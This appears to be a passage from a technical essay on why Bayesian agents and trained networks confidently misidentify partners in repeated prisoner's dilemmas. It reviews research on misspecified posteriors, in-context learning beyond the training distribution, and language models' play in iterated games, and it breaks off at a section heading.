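*The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Yang and Zhu, 2018) shows that when two wrong types are equally close to the truth, the agent usually becomes almost certain of one of them instead of remaining undecided. In the paper's example, a fair coin is tossed to compare two hypotheses, one giving heads a probability of 0.4 and the other 0.6. The posterior lies between 1 and 99 percent in only about 27 percent of experiments after 1,000 tosses, and in about 0.9 percent after a million. In the rest, one hypothesis has a posterior above 99 percent, and chance determines which.

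The same thing happens within a hundred-round game. If a partner cooperates with probability one half each round and the agent's two types cooperate 90 and 10 percent of the time, the agent ends about 76 percent of games more than 99 percent sure of one type. The log odds move up or down by 2.2 each round, so their typical distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of rounds. The agent is less than 99 percent sure only when that distance is below 4.6.

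When one wrong hypothesis is only slightly better than another, Bayesian updating is slow to favor it reliably. Yang and Zhu compared the hypotheses 0.42 and 0.6 for the same fair coin, so 0.42 was slightly closer to the truth. After 1,000 tosses, 0.6 still had a posterior above 99 percent in 14.8 percent of experiments. The method "may become overconfident before it becomes reliable", they write. This happened only when the hypotheses lay on opposite sides of the truth. When they compared 0.4 with 0.42, the posterior correctly favored 0.42.

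Yang and Zhu were trying to explain a problem in evolutionary biology, where Bayesian methods often give near-certain support to family trees that later analyses contradict. Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, found similar behaviour in two other fields. A well-known comparison of nine macroeconomic models had given one of them a posterior of 0.99. When Oelrich and colleagues repeated the comparison on 1,000 resampled versions of the data, 35 percent of the versions gave one model a posterior above 0.99, but the favoured model varied between versions, with five different models favoured in total. A brain-imaging study had placed the entry point of a sound signal in one region with a posterior of 1.00, but some resampled data sets supported another region just as conclusively.

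Oelrich and colleagues then worked out, for linear regression, when the log odds between two wrong models vary most from sample to sample. They vary more when the models approximate the truth in very different ways, when each model has many adjustable parameters that the other lacks, and when the models allow for less randomness than the data contain. A short list of sharply different, nearly deterministic strategies has the first and third of these features. A continuous range of policies is safer in this respect because every policy has close neighbours. Grünwald and van Ommen make the same point with a coin whose bias is assumed to be either 0.2 or 0.8, where the problem disappears once the model includes every value in between. The uniform memory-one pool is a continuous range, so an agent using it should rarely jump between distant types by chance, though the pool still has no policy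 that changes with time.

### A partner that changes halfway

Suppose a partner defects for 50 rounds and then always cooperates, and the agent again lists the 90 percent and 10 percent types with equal priors. Each defection lowers the log odds on the friendly type by ln 9, about 2.2. After 50 defections, the log odds are about −110, or odds of about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup> to one for the unfriendly type. Each cooperation then raises the log odds by the same 2.2, so the odds are even again only after 50 cooperations, at the end of a hundred-round game.

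For nearly all of this time, the agent's forecast barely changes. After 25 straight cooperations, the odds against the friendly type are still about 7 × 10<sup>23</sup> to one, and the agent expects cooperation with probability 0.1. When only one round remains, its forecast has risen to 0.18. The partner in the opening example stops cooperating much sooner, after 30 defections and five cooperations, when the odds are again about 7 × 10<sup>23</sup> to one.

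In an endless game, the posterior would eventually concentrate on the friendly type, since it is closer to a partner that cooperates forever. Results like Berk's describe this long-run outcome, not the posterior after a fixed number of rounds. If the two types are mirror images of each other, certainty that took *n* rounds to build takes another *n* to undo, because Bayes' rule gives the first move as much weight as the latest.

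The delay also depends on how often the unfriendly type cooperates. If it cooperates 1 percent of the time instead of 10, the agent needs 26 cooperations to return to even odds. If it never cooperates, a single cooperation rules it out. When types include some randomness, one slip doesn't rule out a partner's real type, but the agent can also attribute a long run of changed behaviour to chance.

### The agent's own moves

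Both examples, the partner that cooperates 60 percent of the time and the one that changes halfway, hold the agent's own play fixed. In a real game, the agent's moves affect what it sees, and so which type is closest. *Berk–Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) bases a theory of players with wrong models on this effect. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, each player does what is best given its beliefs, and those beliefs are the ones, among those it considers possible, that best fit the results of everyone's play. A player with mistaken beliefs can therefore act in ways that produce results that sustain those beliefs.

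For example, suppose a partner cooperates 90 percent of the time when the agent cooperates and 10 percent of the time when it defects. The agent considers two types: a reciprocator, for which these rates are 90 and 30 percent, and a defector, which cooperates 10 percent of the time whatever the agent does. Each type is exactly right about the partner's response to one of the agent's two moves. If the agent always cooperates, it becomes certain that the partner is a reciprocator, keeps cooperating and earns 0.8 a round. If it always defects, it sees about five cooperations in 50 rounds, which makes the odds about 340 to one in favor of the defector. Defection is the best response to a defector, so the agent keeps defecting and earns 0.2 a round.

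At that point, even an agent that values information has no reason to experiment. Against the reciprocator on its list, steady cooperation would earn at most 10 points more than steady defection over another 50 rounds. With odds of 340 to one against the partner being that reciprocator, the expected gain is at most about 0.03 points, while cooperating once with a defector loses a full point.

### Adding evidence instead of multiplying it

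Bayes' rule multiplies the probabilities that a type assigned to the partner's successive moves. Albrecht and colleagues call the result the product posterior. It suits a partner that keeps one type throughout but, as described earlier, becomes undefined when a partner switches at random between two types, one that always plays A and one that always plays B.

Their alternative, the sum posterior, adds the probabilities:

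$$L(H\mid\theta)=\sum_{\tau}\pi_\theta(a_\tau)$$

The agent multiplies this total by the type's prior and rescales as before. One bad prediction now adds little to a type's total but cannot erase it. Against the partner that switches between A and B equally often, each type's total grows half the time, so the agent correctly learns that the partner uses each type half the time. The method is meant for partners that move between several simple types, which Albrecht and Ramamoorthy had allowed for in earlier experiments with human players.

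The sum posterior can fail to converge on the correct type even when the partner never changes. In another example from Albrecht and colleagues, one type always plays A, the other plays A or B with equal probability, and the partner is of the first type. Every round adds 1 to the correct type's total and 0.5 to the other's. The agent's probabilities therefore settle at 2/3 for the correct type and 1/3 for the other, whereas the product posterior would converge on the correct type.

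For the partner that cooperated 30 times in 50 rounds, the sum posterior gives odds of 29 to 21 for the friendly type instead of 3.5 billion to one. The agent then expects cooperation with probability 0.56, close to the true 0.6. For the partner that changes after round 50, the two methods give these forecasts of cooperation in the next round:

| Rounds played | Cooperations so far | Product posterior | Sum posterior |
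|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 60 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 75 | 25 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| 90 | 40 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| 99 | 49 | 0.18 | 0.50 |

The sum posterior responds to the change at once, but it doesn't favour the friendly type any sooner, because both methods reach even odds at round 100. Its caution also makes the agent's predictions worse when the list is right. If the partner is the friendly type, the agent's probability for that type levels off at 82 percent, and the agent goes on expecting cooperation with probability 0.76 instead of 0.9.

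Albrecht and colleagues prove that the sum posterior learns the correct probabilities if, on average over time, the types stop choosing the same actions as one another and stop acting randomly. The friendly and unfriendly types meet neither condition, because both give every move a positive probability in every round. The proof also assumes that the agent's list contains every type the partner uses.

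## Whether trained networks follow the Bayesian ideal with unfamiliar partners

The argument for confident misidentification describes an agent that applies Bayes' rule to a list of types. A trained network contains no such list, so the argument applies to it only if the network behaves as the Bayesian agent would when a partner comes from outside the training support. Mikulik and colleagues found near-perfect agreement between networks and Bayesian agents, but only on tasks from the training distribution. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) proves, for a simplified transformer and also for tasks like those in training, that the gap between the network and the Bayesian predictor shrinks as the network and its training data grow together.

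Matching the Bayesian ideal in training barely constrains what a network does after a rare history. By the end of round 34 in the opening example, the partner has defected 30 times and then cooperated four times, while the agent has always defected. Two uniformly drawn memory-one policies produce this history in about one game in 1.8 million, so it probably would not appear in the 200,000 recorded games with which Weis and colleagues started training their predictive learner. A network's forecast after round 34 therefore depends on how it generalises from other histories, and a bad forecast there would add almost nothing to its training loss.

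If a task has zero probability in training, the training distribution doesn't determine the right answer. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) make this point in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* about language models that receive unfamiliar instructions. A posterior over training tasks cannot select a task that was absent from training, but a model may still complete it as a series of familiar steps. A partner that defects for 30 rounds and then plays tit-for-tat can be divided this way, since both parts are memory-one policies. However, Tong and colleagues assume that someone supplies the division into steps, whereas an agent would have to notice the change at round 31 itself.

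A network that departs from Bayes' rule may also do worse than the Bayesian agent. *BayesFlow 2* (2026), which describes software for training networks to output posteriors, contrasts such networks with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of sampling algorithms. Once converged, these algorithms return the posterior that Bayes' rule gives for the assumed model, even if the model is wrong. A network given data unlike its training simulations can drift away from that posterior, and its output may not match any coherent Bayesian update. *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency* (2025) also warns that when a network chooses between candidate models, a task much like choosing a partner's type, its choice can be arbitrarily wrong if the candidates are wrong.

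### Training on part of a sphere

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, tested whether networks stay within their training support. In their main experiment, a task is a list of ten hidden weights. The correct answer for any ten input numbers is the sum of each input times its weight:

$$y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_{10}x_{10}$$

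The weights form a vector of length one, so every task is a point on the surface of a ten-dimensional sphere. For each task, a transformer receives 50 examples of inputs and answers and has to predict the answer to the latest input.

Goddard and colleagues trained each network only on tasks from a cap of the sphere, meaning all points within a chosen angle of a fixed pole. A 90-degree cap is half the sphere and a 180-degree cap is all of it. They trained twelve networks on caps from 15 to 180 degrees, then tested them on narrow bands of tasks at different distances from the pole.

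A Bayesian whose prior covers only the cap must choose a vector within it, and the best possible choice is the point nearest the true vector. Assuming it finds that point is generous, because if the answers contain no noise, every point in the cap contradicts the examples and Bayes' rule gives no posterior. For a task 175 degrees from the pole, the nearest point of a 120-degree cap is 55 degrees away, which gives a mean squared error of about 0.85. With a 45-degree cap, the error is about 3.3. Always answering zero would give an error of 1, so choosing the nearest known task can be worse than ignoring the examples.

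Networks trained on caps narrower than about 120 degrees did well inside the cap and poorly outside it, though caps of 45 degrees or more gave some ability outside. Networks trained on caps wider than about 120 degrees did about equally well everywhere, including on tasks almost opposite the pole. On those tasks they beat the Bayesian estimator, which they could not have done if they had learned to imitate it.

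A 120-degree cap covers about 94 percent of a ten-dimensional sphere, so the networks that generalised fully had trained on nearly the whole range of tasks. A 45-degree cap, which was enough for partial success, covers less than 1 percent. In three dimensions a 120-degree cap covers 75 percent, but the threshold for full generalisation was still near 120 degrees. This suggests that the angle between new and familiar tasks matters more than the share of tasks left out.

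Adding noise with a variance of 0.25 to the answers moved the threshold to about 135 degrees. Networks with two, three and ten layers all had the same threshold. The threshold was about 135 degrees for a classification task and either 60 or 135 degrees for a nonlinear task, depending on how Goddard and colleagues drew the parameters.

With only a few examples, the networks trained on narrow caps did better on tasks inside the cap than ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a linear rule without assuming anything about the weights. The networks trained on wide caps performed much like least squares. An agent that has to respond to its partner within a few rounds would also gain from a narrow prior, as long as the partner fits it.

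In a further experiment with 480 networks, Goddard and colleagues varied the width of the cap and the number of distinct training tasks, from 4 to 2,048. They found three phases. Networks trained on too few tasks learned those tasks but failed on others, even inside the cap. Networks trained on many tasks from a narrow cap handled new tasks inside it but not outside. Only networks trained on many tasks from a wide cap handled new tasks both inside and outside it.

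### Recognising a known task or estimating a new one

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain why the number of tasks matters. They drew a fixed set of tasks from a broad distribution, trained transformers only on that set, and compared the networks with two Bayesian predictors. The memorising predictor has a posterior over the tasks in the set, so it is the Bayesian agent with a list of types. The generalising predictor has a posterior over the whole distribution.

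One of their tasks is to forecast the colour of the next ball from an urn. The memorising predictor works out which of the training urns it is probably facing and forecasts that urn's colours. The generalising predictor counts the balls drawn so far, adds one to the count of every colour, and forecasts in proportion. Wurgaft and colleagues describe a network's forecast as a weighted average of the two. They model the weight *p* on the memorising predictor as

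$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L-\Delta K$$

where *N* is the amount of training, Δ*L* is how much memorising reduces the training error, and Δ*K* is how much more complex the memorising predictor is. The constants γ and α, and a third that sets the size of Δ*K*, come from fitting the model to the networks' forecasts.

Early in training, the complexity term dominates and the network generalises. As training continues, the gain from memorising grows, and the network may switch to memorising and lose its ability to handle new tasks. Adding tasks delays the switch more than proportionally, and wider networks memorise more readily. Across the three kinds of task that Wurgaft and colleagues studied, the model's weights correlated at 0.98 or 0.99 with how close the networks were to the memorising predictor.

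The two predictors can differ sharply on a reformed cooperator. After the partner's fourth cooperative move in the opening example, a memorising predictor limited to the friendly and unfriendly types, which cooperate 90 and 10 percent of the time, gives another cooperation a probability of 0.1. A generalising predictor for the uniform memory-one pool gives it a probability of 0.8, because this partner has cooperated every time after its own one-sided cooperation. The generalising predictor has no evidence, though, about how the partner would respond to cooperation.

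The generalising predictor's support is still limited to the distribution behind the training set. Wurgaft and colleagues tested new tasks only from that distribution. Their results show how a network can avoid treating every partner as one it trained with, but not how it would treat a partner from outside that distribution.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) examined the internal workings of networks that perform these two kinds of inference in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*. They trained small two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of ten-state Markov chains. This task resembles the partner problem, because a memory-one partner's moves form a two-state Markov chain when the agent always defects.

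When trained on fewer than about 94 chains, the networks learned to recognise which chain they were seeing and recall its transition probabilities. One part of the network turned each pair of neighbouring states into a list of numbers, another averaged these lists over the sequence, and a third converted the average into a forecast. When Gibson and colleagues inserted the average from one chain's sequence while the network was reading another's, the network forecast as if it were reading the first chain. Further tests indicated that the average encodes a posterior over the known chains rather than the transition frequencies. This is good evidence that a network can contain something like a list of types. These networks did not generalise to new chains.

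With more than about 94 chains, the networks instead developed a circuit that finds earlier occurrences of the current state and counts what followed them, which also works for new chains. Longer training eventually returns the network to memorising if there are fewer than an estimated 7,000 chains, but with more than that it should keep generalising. This upper limit seems to depend on how many chains the network can store and recall. In a simplified version of the memorising circuit, removing one layer from the part that produces the forecast cut the limit by a factor of ten.

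The lower threshold depends on which circuit develops faster. When Gibson and colleagues gave the network the identity of each chain during training, memorising became easier and the threshold rose about tenfold. Labelling the partners in a training pool might make an agent more likely to memorise them.

Neither circuit is well suited to a partner that changes its behavior halfway through the sequence. Both average over the whole sequence, so the partner's early actions count as much as its recent ones in the same situation.

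### Familiar partners in new proportions

A network has a stronger guarantee when the test tasks all belong to the training support but occur in different proportions. Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, prove such a result for regression, where the network estimates an unknown curve from noisy examples. Their bound on the network's average squared error is

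$$4R\sqrt{\{\chi^2(\mu,\pi)+1\}\,\varepsilon}+2B$$

Here π is the training distribution of tasks and μ is the test distribution. *R* limits the size of the correct answers, ε is how much worse the network does than the Bayesian predictor on training tasks, and *B* is the Bayesian predictor's error on the test tasks. The chi-squared divergence, χ²(μ, π), measures how much more common some tasks are in testing than in training.

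If the test tasks are a random sample from a group that made up a fraction *f* of training, the divergence plus one equals 1/*f*. If a similar bound held for partners, testing an agent only on the 0.001% of memory-one policies closest to tit-for-tat would multiply the first term by about 316. A larger network and more training could offset this by reducing ε. Ma and colleagues prove that, for any fixed limit on the divergence, a large enough network with enough training data learns from examples at the best possible rate.

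For a partner outside the support, the divergence is infinite, so the bound is useless. Even inside the support, the bound guarantees only that the network's predictions are close to the Bayesian predictor's, including when those are wrong. Ma and colleagues list a change in support among the cases where further training on the new tasks may help.

More diverse training does not always help either. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) derives an exact formula for the error of a simplified transformer on linear tasks. More diverse training can reduce or increase that error, depending on how well the training tasks match the test tasks.

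Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, trained transformers to fit polynomials with coefficients between −1 and 1. On straight lines, the mean squared error was about 0.00001 within that range, but 0.62 when the coefficients ranged from −3 to 3 and 27 when they ranged from −10 to 10. Least squares stayed exact throughout. Widening the range of the training data changed the size of the transformers' errors but not the pattern.

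A normalisation step before the output limited how large these networks' answers could be; the networks were not choosing the nearest familiar line. When an input lay far outside the training range, the first layer also concentrated its attention on very few positions, the equivalent of 1.8 in one test. Neither removing the output limit nor forcing the network to spread its attention solved the problem. An output limit matters less for forecasting moves, because probabilities never exceed one. Narrowed attention could matter more, because an agent would then react to a few moves instead of the whole history.

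Applied to partners, these results suggest that a network's behaviour depends on its training pool. The pool sizes are rough because the thresholds vary with the network and the task.

| Training pool | Expected response to a new partner | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A few dozen fixed policies | Treats it as one of the stored policies | Gibson and colleagues; Wurgaft and colleagues |
| Hundreds or thousands of fixed policies | Estimates its habits from its moves, but may go back to stored policies after longer training | Gibson and colleagues; Wurgaft and colleagues |
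| Many policies of similar kinds | Copes if it is of those kinds and otherwise does badly | Goddard and colleagues |
| Many policies of very different kinds | May also cope with some kinds it has never met | Goddard and colleagues |
| Any broad pool, with its partners in new proportions at test time | Stays close to the Bayesian agent if the network and its training are large enough | Ma and colleagues |

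Weis and colleagues drew a new policy from their uniform memory-one pool for every game, so their agents had no fixed list to memorise. The policies were all of one kind, though. The full training mixture is broader, but nobody has measured how broad a pool must be before an agent can cope with partners from outside it.

### From forecasting sequences to playing games

In all of these experiments, the network predicts data that its output cannot affect, whereas in a game, the agent's moves influence the histories it trains on. An agent that has learned to defect rarely sees how partners respond to cooperation, so its training hardly constrains what it expects them to do when it cooperates.

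The linear tasks are also unusually favourable to generalisation. Ten noise-free examples are generally enough to determine ten weights, so least squares recovers them anywhere on the sphere, and a network trained on a wide cap can learn something close to least squares. No comparable method can recover every possible partner's policy, because many policies fit any finite history. Goddard and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to measure the similarity of tasks outside the linear setting. For example, there is no agreed measure of how similar always-defect is to a policy that switches from defecting to cooperating after 30 rounds.

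They also note that other researchers found that transformers mostly failed when the relation between inputs and answers changed between training and testing, even after varied training. A new kind of partner may resemble this harder case, since it can respond to the same situation in a way that no training partner did.

Another difference is that most of this evidence comes from transformers, whereas Weis and colleagues trained recurrent networks. Gibson and colleagues suggest that a recurrent network could also contain their recognition circuit, but they did not test one.

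Experiments with agents that act, but have no partner reacting to them, give further reason for caution. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) describes agents that earned close to the best possible reward on one task without internal states that matched Bayesian beliefs. In another task, agents trained with observations that were 70 percent accurate were tested with observations that were 80 percent accurate. Despite earning good rewards in training, a standard meta-learned agent scored −25.6 on average after this small change, while an agent with an added module for predicting observations scored −15.9, which was close to optimal.

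### Which premises survive

The first premise is that the agent assigns zero probability to any unlisted policy. This describes networks trained on a small fixed pool fairly well, since Gibson and colleagues found something close to a posterior over known chains inside theirs. It is less accurate for networks trained on many varied tasks, which can estimate a new task directly. In the sphere experiments, some of these networks succeeded well outside their training support.

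The premise that evidence only compares known types with one another has similar limits. A network that counts what followed each situation can predict a partner's moves without first identifying which training partner that partner resembles. The network still relies on an assumption about what to count, and a partner that changes its rule over time violates that assumption.

The premise with the least evidence is that one type's advantage multiplies from round to round. None of these experiments tracked how a network's confidence in a known type grows while it watches a partner from outside the support. A network might become overconfident in some other way. *Bayesian Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Laplace Variational Recurrent Networks* (de Vries, He and colleagues, 2025) found that meta-learned agents were overconfident when they kept a single best estimate of the task instead of a spread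 of possibilities. The agents' estimates also failed a test of consistency, which means approaching the truth as data accumulate.

It is therefore reasonable to expect confident misidentification from an agent trained on a small or narrow pool of partners. Whether it would also occur in an agent trained on a large and varied pool is an open question. The Bayesian calculations do not reliably predict how confident either agent would be or how quickly it would recover. If its partner changed halfway through a game, a trained network might recover sooner than the Bayesian agent, later, or not at all.

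## Defecting on a reformed cooperator and trusting a novel defector

An agent's own moves determine which of its partner's habits it can observe, and an agent that has begun to defect may observe very little. Suppose an agent initially considers two types of partner equally likely. A mirror repeats the agent's previous move 90 percent of the time, and a defector defects 90 percent of the time, whatever the agent does. The agent cooperates twice, and the partner defects in response both times. Each defection had a probability of 0.1 if the partner is a mirror and 0.9 if it is a defector, so the odds are now 81 to 1 that the partner is a defector.

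From then on the agent defects. Both types answer defection with defection 90 percent of the time, so the partner's further moves don't change the odds. They are still 81 to 1 at the end of the game, even though each round of mutual defection looks like confirmation.

Suppose this partner defects for 30 rounds, then reforms and copies the agent's previous move from round 31 on. The agent defected in round 30, so the partner defects in round 31 too, and nothing visible changes. The agent keeps defecting and earns nothing. If it had cooperated from round 31, it would have lost one point and then earned 1 in each of the remaining 69 rounds. A partner that cooperated first, as in the opening example, would fare no better with this agent, because both types cooperate in reply to defection with probability 0.1. Five such replies in a row therefore leave the odds unchanged at 81 to 1.

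The agent may have good reason to stop cooperating when it does. Against the mirror, steady cooperation earns 0.8 points a round and steady defection earns 0.2, so over the remaining 97 rounds cooperation would gain the agent about 58 points if its partner were the mirror. The agent gives that a probability of 1 in 82, which makes the expected gain about 0.7 points, less than the 1 point it would lose by cooperating even once with the defector. An agent that correctly weighs the value of information therefore stops cooperating after its partner has twice met cooperation with defection, and it never finds out that its partner has changed.

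In 1993, Drew Fudenberg and David Levine named this situation a self-confirming equilibrium, in which the players' beliefs agree with everything they observe but may be wrong about what would happen if they acted differently. The example in which an agent's steady defection misled it about a reciprocating partner was slightly different, because defection produced misleading evidence there, whereas here it produces none.

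Weis and colleagues use a related idea to describe where the training of their predictive learner can settle. Each agent plays the best response according to its own predictive model, which is exactly right about the histories that occur. Nothing constrains the model's predictions about moves the agent never makes. In their proof, they assume the model predicts that an untried move brings the lowest possible reward forever after. An agent that never cooperates could hold that view of cooperation for a whole game without any round contradicting it.

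The belief stops changing only if the agent never cooperates. If the agent cooperates by accident in one round out of twenty, it does so three or four times in the last 70 rounds. Each time the partner reciprocates, the odds fall by a factor of nine, so two such exchanges would bring them from 81 to 1 down to even.

In *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games*, Poland and Hutter (2005) simulated a Bayesian agent that lacked this kind of accidental exploration. Its prior was uniform over partners that remember one round, much like the memory-one pool. It kept a separate count for each combination of last moves, so after seeing a hundred replies to its defections, it would still put the chance that a partner would reply to cooperation with cooperation at one half. It planned up to eight moves ahead. The agent soon learned to cooperate with tit-for-tat and with a partner that cooperated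 only after two cooperative moves in a row.

Poland and Hutter's agent never learned to cooperate with a partner that required three cooperative moves in a row. No memory-one policy behaves like this partner, though one that returns to cooperation with a probability of about 0.57 takes as many rounds on average. Poland and Hutter explain that the agent assigned such a low probability to a rewarding run of three cooperative moves that it would have had to plan much further ahead to find the benefit. A second algorithm, which occasionally tried options at random, learned to cooperate with all three partners, but it was far slower and was given games of 20,000 rounds instead of 100. *A Predictive Strategy for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2020) describes the same dependence on exploration in another program that models its opponents. Without exploration, that program always defected and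 earned only the payoff for mutual defection.

Language models sometimes state the relevant doubt but don't act on it. In a game recorded in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), after eight mutual defections in a row, Google's Gemini wrote in its reasoning that the opponent might have become "locked into mutual defection", which would be a reason to try cooperating. It then compared only the next round's payoffs and defected again.

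### When persistent defection is a mistake

Defecting on a partner that has turned cooperative is often the right choice for an agent that cares only about its own points. The following table gives the agent's earnings over the last 70 rounds against five partners that all defected for the first 30.

| Partner's behaviour from round 31 | Agent keeps defecting | Agent always cooperates |
|---|---|---|
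| Always cooperates | 140 | 70 |
| Cooperates 80 percent of the time after the agent cooperates and 40 percent after it defects | about 56 | about 41 |
| Cooperates for five rounds, then gives up if the agent has not joined in | 10 | 70 |
| Copies the agent's previous move | 0 | 68 |
| Cooperates once, then always defects | 2 | −68 |

Persistent defection earns less than cooperation only against the third and fourth partners, whose cooperation depends strongly enough on the agent's. Cooperating earns more only if it raises the partner's cooperation rate by more than 50 percentage points, and it raises the second partner's by 40. Steady defection also earns more against a partner that starts cooperating unconditionally, so such a partner is not a reformed cooperator as defined earlier.

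The better choice also depends on how many rounds remain. An agent that defects earns 10 points from the partner that cooperates for five rounds before giving up, so steady cooperation earns more only if more than ten rounds remain. With the partner that copies the agent, three remaining rounds are enough for cooperation to earn more.

Someone who cared about both players would judge the first row differently, because exploiting an unconditional cooperator produces a total of one point a round and mutual cooperation produces two. That is an objection to the agent's goals, and its beliefs about the partner may still be accurate.

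*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) shows how hard it is to infer a mistaken belief from unforgiving play. GPT-4 played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against simple programs, one of which defected in the first round and cooperated in all the others. GPT-4 never cooperated with this program after the first round. It may have failed to recognise a reformed partner, but it defected in every round even when the researchers told it in advance exactly what the program would do, which earned it the most points.

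Akata and colleagues then told GPT-4 that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, and this time GPT-4 went back to cooperating in round 3. The hint suggested that the first defection was a cooperative partner's mistake, an explanation GPT-4 had not acted on before.

### Mistaking a conditional cooperator for an easy target

An agent with a richer list of types can make the same poor choice for the opposite reason. In the opening example, by the end of round 35, the partner has defected 30 times and then cooperated five times, and the agent has always defected. A Bayesian agent whose prior is the uniform memory-one pool has seen the partner cooperate four times out of four after being exploited in the previous round, so it expects the partner to cooperate again with probability 5/6.

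The agent has never cooperated, so its forecast for the partner's behaviour after a round of mutual cooperation is still 1/2. On these figures, the partner seems more likely to keep cooperating if the agent exploits it than if the agent cooperates. If the agent keeps defecting, it expects nearly 13 more cooperative moves in a row from the partner, worth about 25 points. It expects steady cooperation to earn roughly zero points a round in the long run, because the pool's policies on average respond with cooperation only half the time. The agent's forecasts alone therefore favour defection, though an agent that plans well might still cooperate for a few rounds as an experiment.

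In round 36 the partner gives up on cooperating. The agent lowers its forecast for that situation from 5/6 to 5/7 and treats the partner as an easy target that has lapsed. It never learns that the partner was waiting for cooperation in return.

The agent that considered only the mirror and the defector also defected in round 36, but it expected the partner to defect. Its forecast of cooperation was 0.1, compared with 0.83 for the pool agent. The two agents' recorded moves would be identical, so an experimenter has to look at an agent's forecasts to tell whether it thinks its partner is hostile or exploitable. The predictive learner of Weis and colleagues produces these forecasts as part of its normal operation. An actor-critic learner does not explicitly forecast its partner's moves.

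### Measuring a model's beliefs sentence by sentence

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) measured the beliefs and intended moves of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters. This general language model was not trained on a pool of game partners, but like a meta-learned agent, it adapts to a partner from the history while its weights stay fixed. It played 250 games of 30 rounds, 50 against each of five opponents: always-cooperate, always-defect, tit-for-tat, grim trigger, and a player that cooperated at random half the time.

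The model wrote out its reasoning before every move. The researchers cut this reasoning off after each sentence and asked two multiple-choice questions: which of the five strategies the opponent was following, and what the model's next move would be. They recorded the probability of each answer, so they could track how the model's belief and decision changed within a single round.

Against always-cooperate, the average probability the model gave to the right strategy at the end of its reasoning rose from 0.65 in the first ten rounds to 0.98 in the next ten and 1.0 in the last ten. Against tit-for-tat, this probability fell from 0.56 to 0.48 to 0.43, while the model's probability of defecting rose from 0.55 to 0.73. As mutual defections accumulated, the model increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for always-defect. These averages combine games in which the model correctly identified tit-for-tat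 and tended to cooperate with games in which it stopped identifying its opponent correctly.

In 94.6 percent of the tit-for-tat rounds where the model ended up misidentifying its opponent, it had identified the opponent correctly earlier in its reasoning. In round 10 of one game, the probability of tit-for-tat was close to 1 from about the 50th sentence to the 67th, where the model returned in its reasoning to one of its own earlier defections. By the 75th sentence, the probability of tit-for-tat was close to zero and the probability of defecting was rising.

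Reasoning helped against the other four opponents but hurt against tit-for-tat, where the model's probability of cooperating fell from 0.71 before it wrote anything to 0.35 after its full reasoning. Once the model had misidentified its opponent, it rarely reconsidered. Sentences expressing confusion became rarer as the games went on, and Tirapongprasert and colleagues conclude that the model's confidence grew whether or not its belief was right.

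The defections were mistakes under this game's payoffs. Mutual cooperation earned 3 points, mutual defection 1, defecting alone 5 and cooperating alone 0, and the prompt gave a 70 percent chance of another round each time. After a mutual defection, returning to cooperation with tit-for-tat is worth 7 points on average, while continuing to defect is worth 3.3. Against always-defect, one attempt at cooperation loses a point. If always-defect is the only alternative, the attempt is worth making when the probability of tit-for-tat is above about 21 percent. The model's average probability for tit-for-tat was always well above that, though it was presumably far lower in the games where the model had lost track.

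The opponents in the study were standard strategies that almost certainly appeared in the model's training text. The model confused one familiar type with another, so the study does not show how it would behave with a partner that fits none of the familiar types.

The model's input also covered only the ten most recent rounds. If all ten were mutual defections, then tit-for-tat, always-defect and a grim trigger that the model had already set off would fit them equally well. An ideal reasoner with equal priors would give each a probability of about one third. The probability of tit-for-tat should therefore fall somewhat, and Tirapongprasert and colleagues warn that a low probability for the true opponent is not always an error. But ten mutual defections cannot justify near-certainty that the opponent is always-defect.

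A longer record would not necessarily have helped. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) let copies of the same language model play each other for up to 500 rounds and varied how many past rounds they could see. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1 percent of the time when it saw two rounds, 36.2 percent when it saw five and 20.6 percent when it saw 80. Five of the other six models almost always cooperated whenever they could see at least one past round. Cooperation declined with a longer record in 18 of the 28 combinations of seven models and four games.

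To separate the effect of the record's length from that of its contents, Liu and colleagues also replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds in a trust game with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested. As in the study by Tirapongprasert and colleagues, written reasoning could do harm. With 80 rounds visible, Llama-3.3-70B always cooperated in one game when it answered directly, but only 6.9 percent of the time when it reasoned first. These results suggest that a record full of old defections can keep a model from resuming cooperation. They do not establish misidentification, because the partner in a failing game really had been defecting.

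A partner can sometimes break the pattern by making a large enough concession. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports a test of a Gemini agent in a Cournot game, where two firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. After both players had settled on a cooperative output of 3.75, the researchers raised the opponent's output to 5.625, and the agent retaliated by raising its own to 5. When they cut the opponent's output to 2.5, the agent went back to 3.75. This was a single test, and the betrayal was brief and followed several rounds of cooperation. Restoring cooperation would be harder for a partner that had defected 30 times.

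### Trusting a partner that turns

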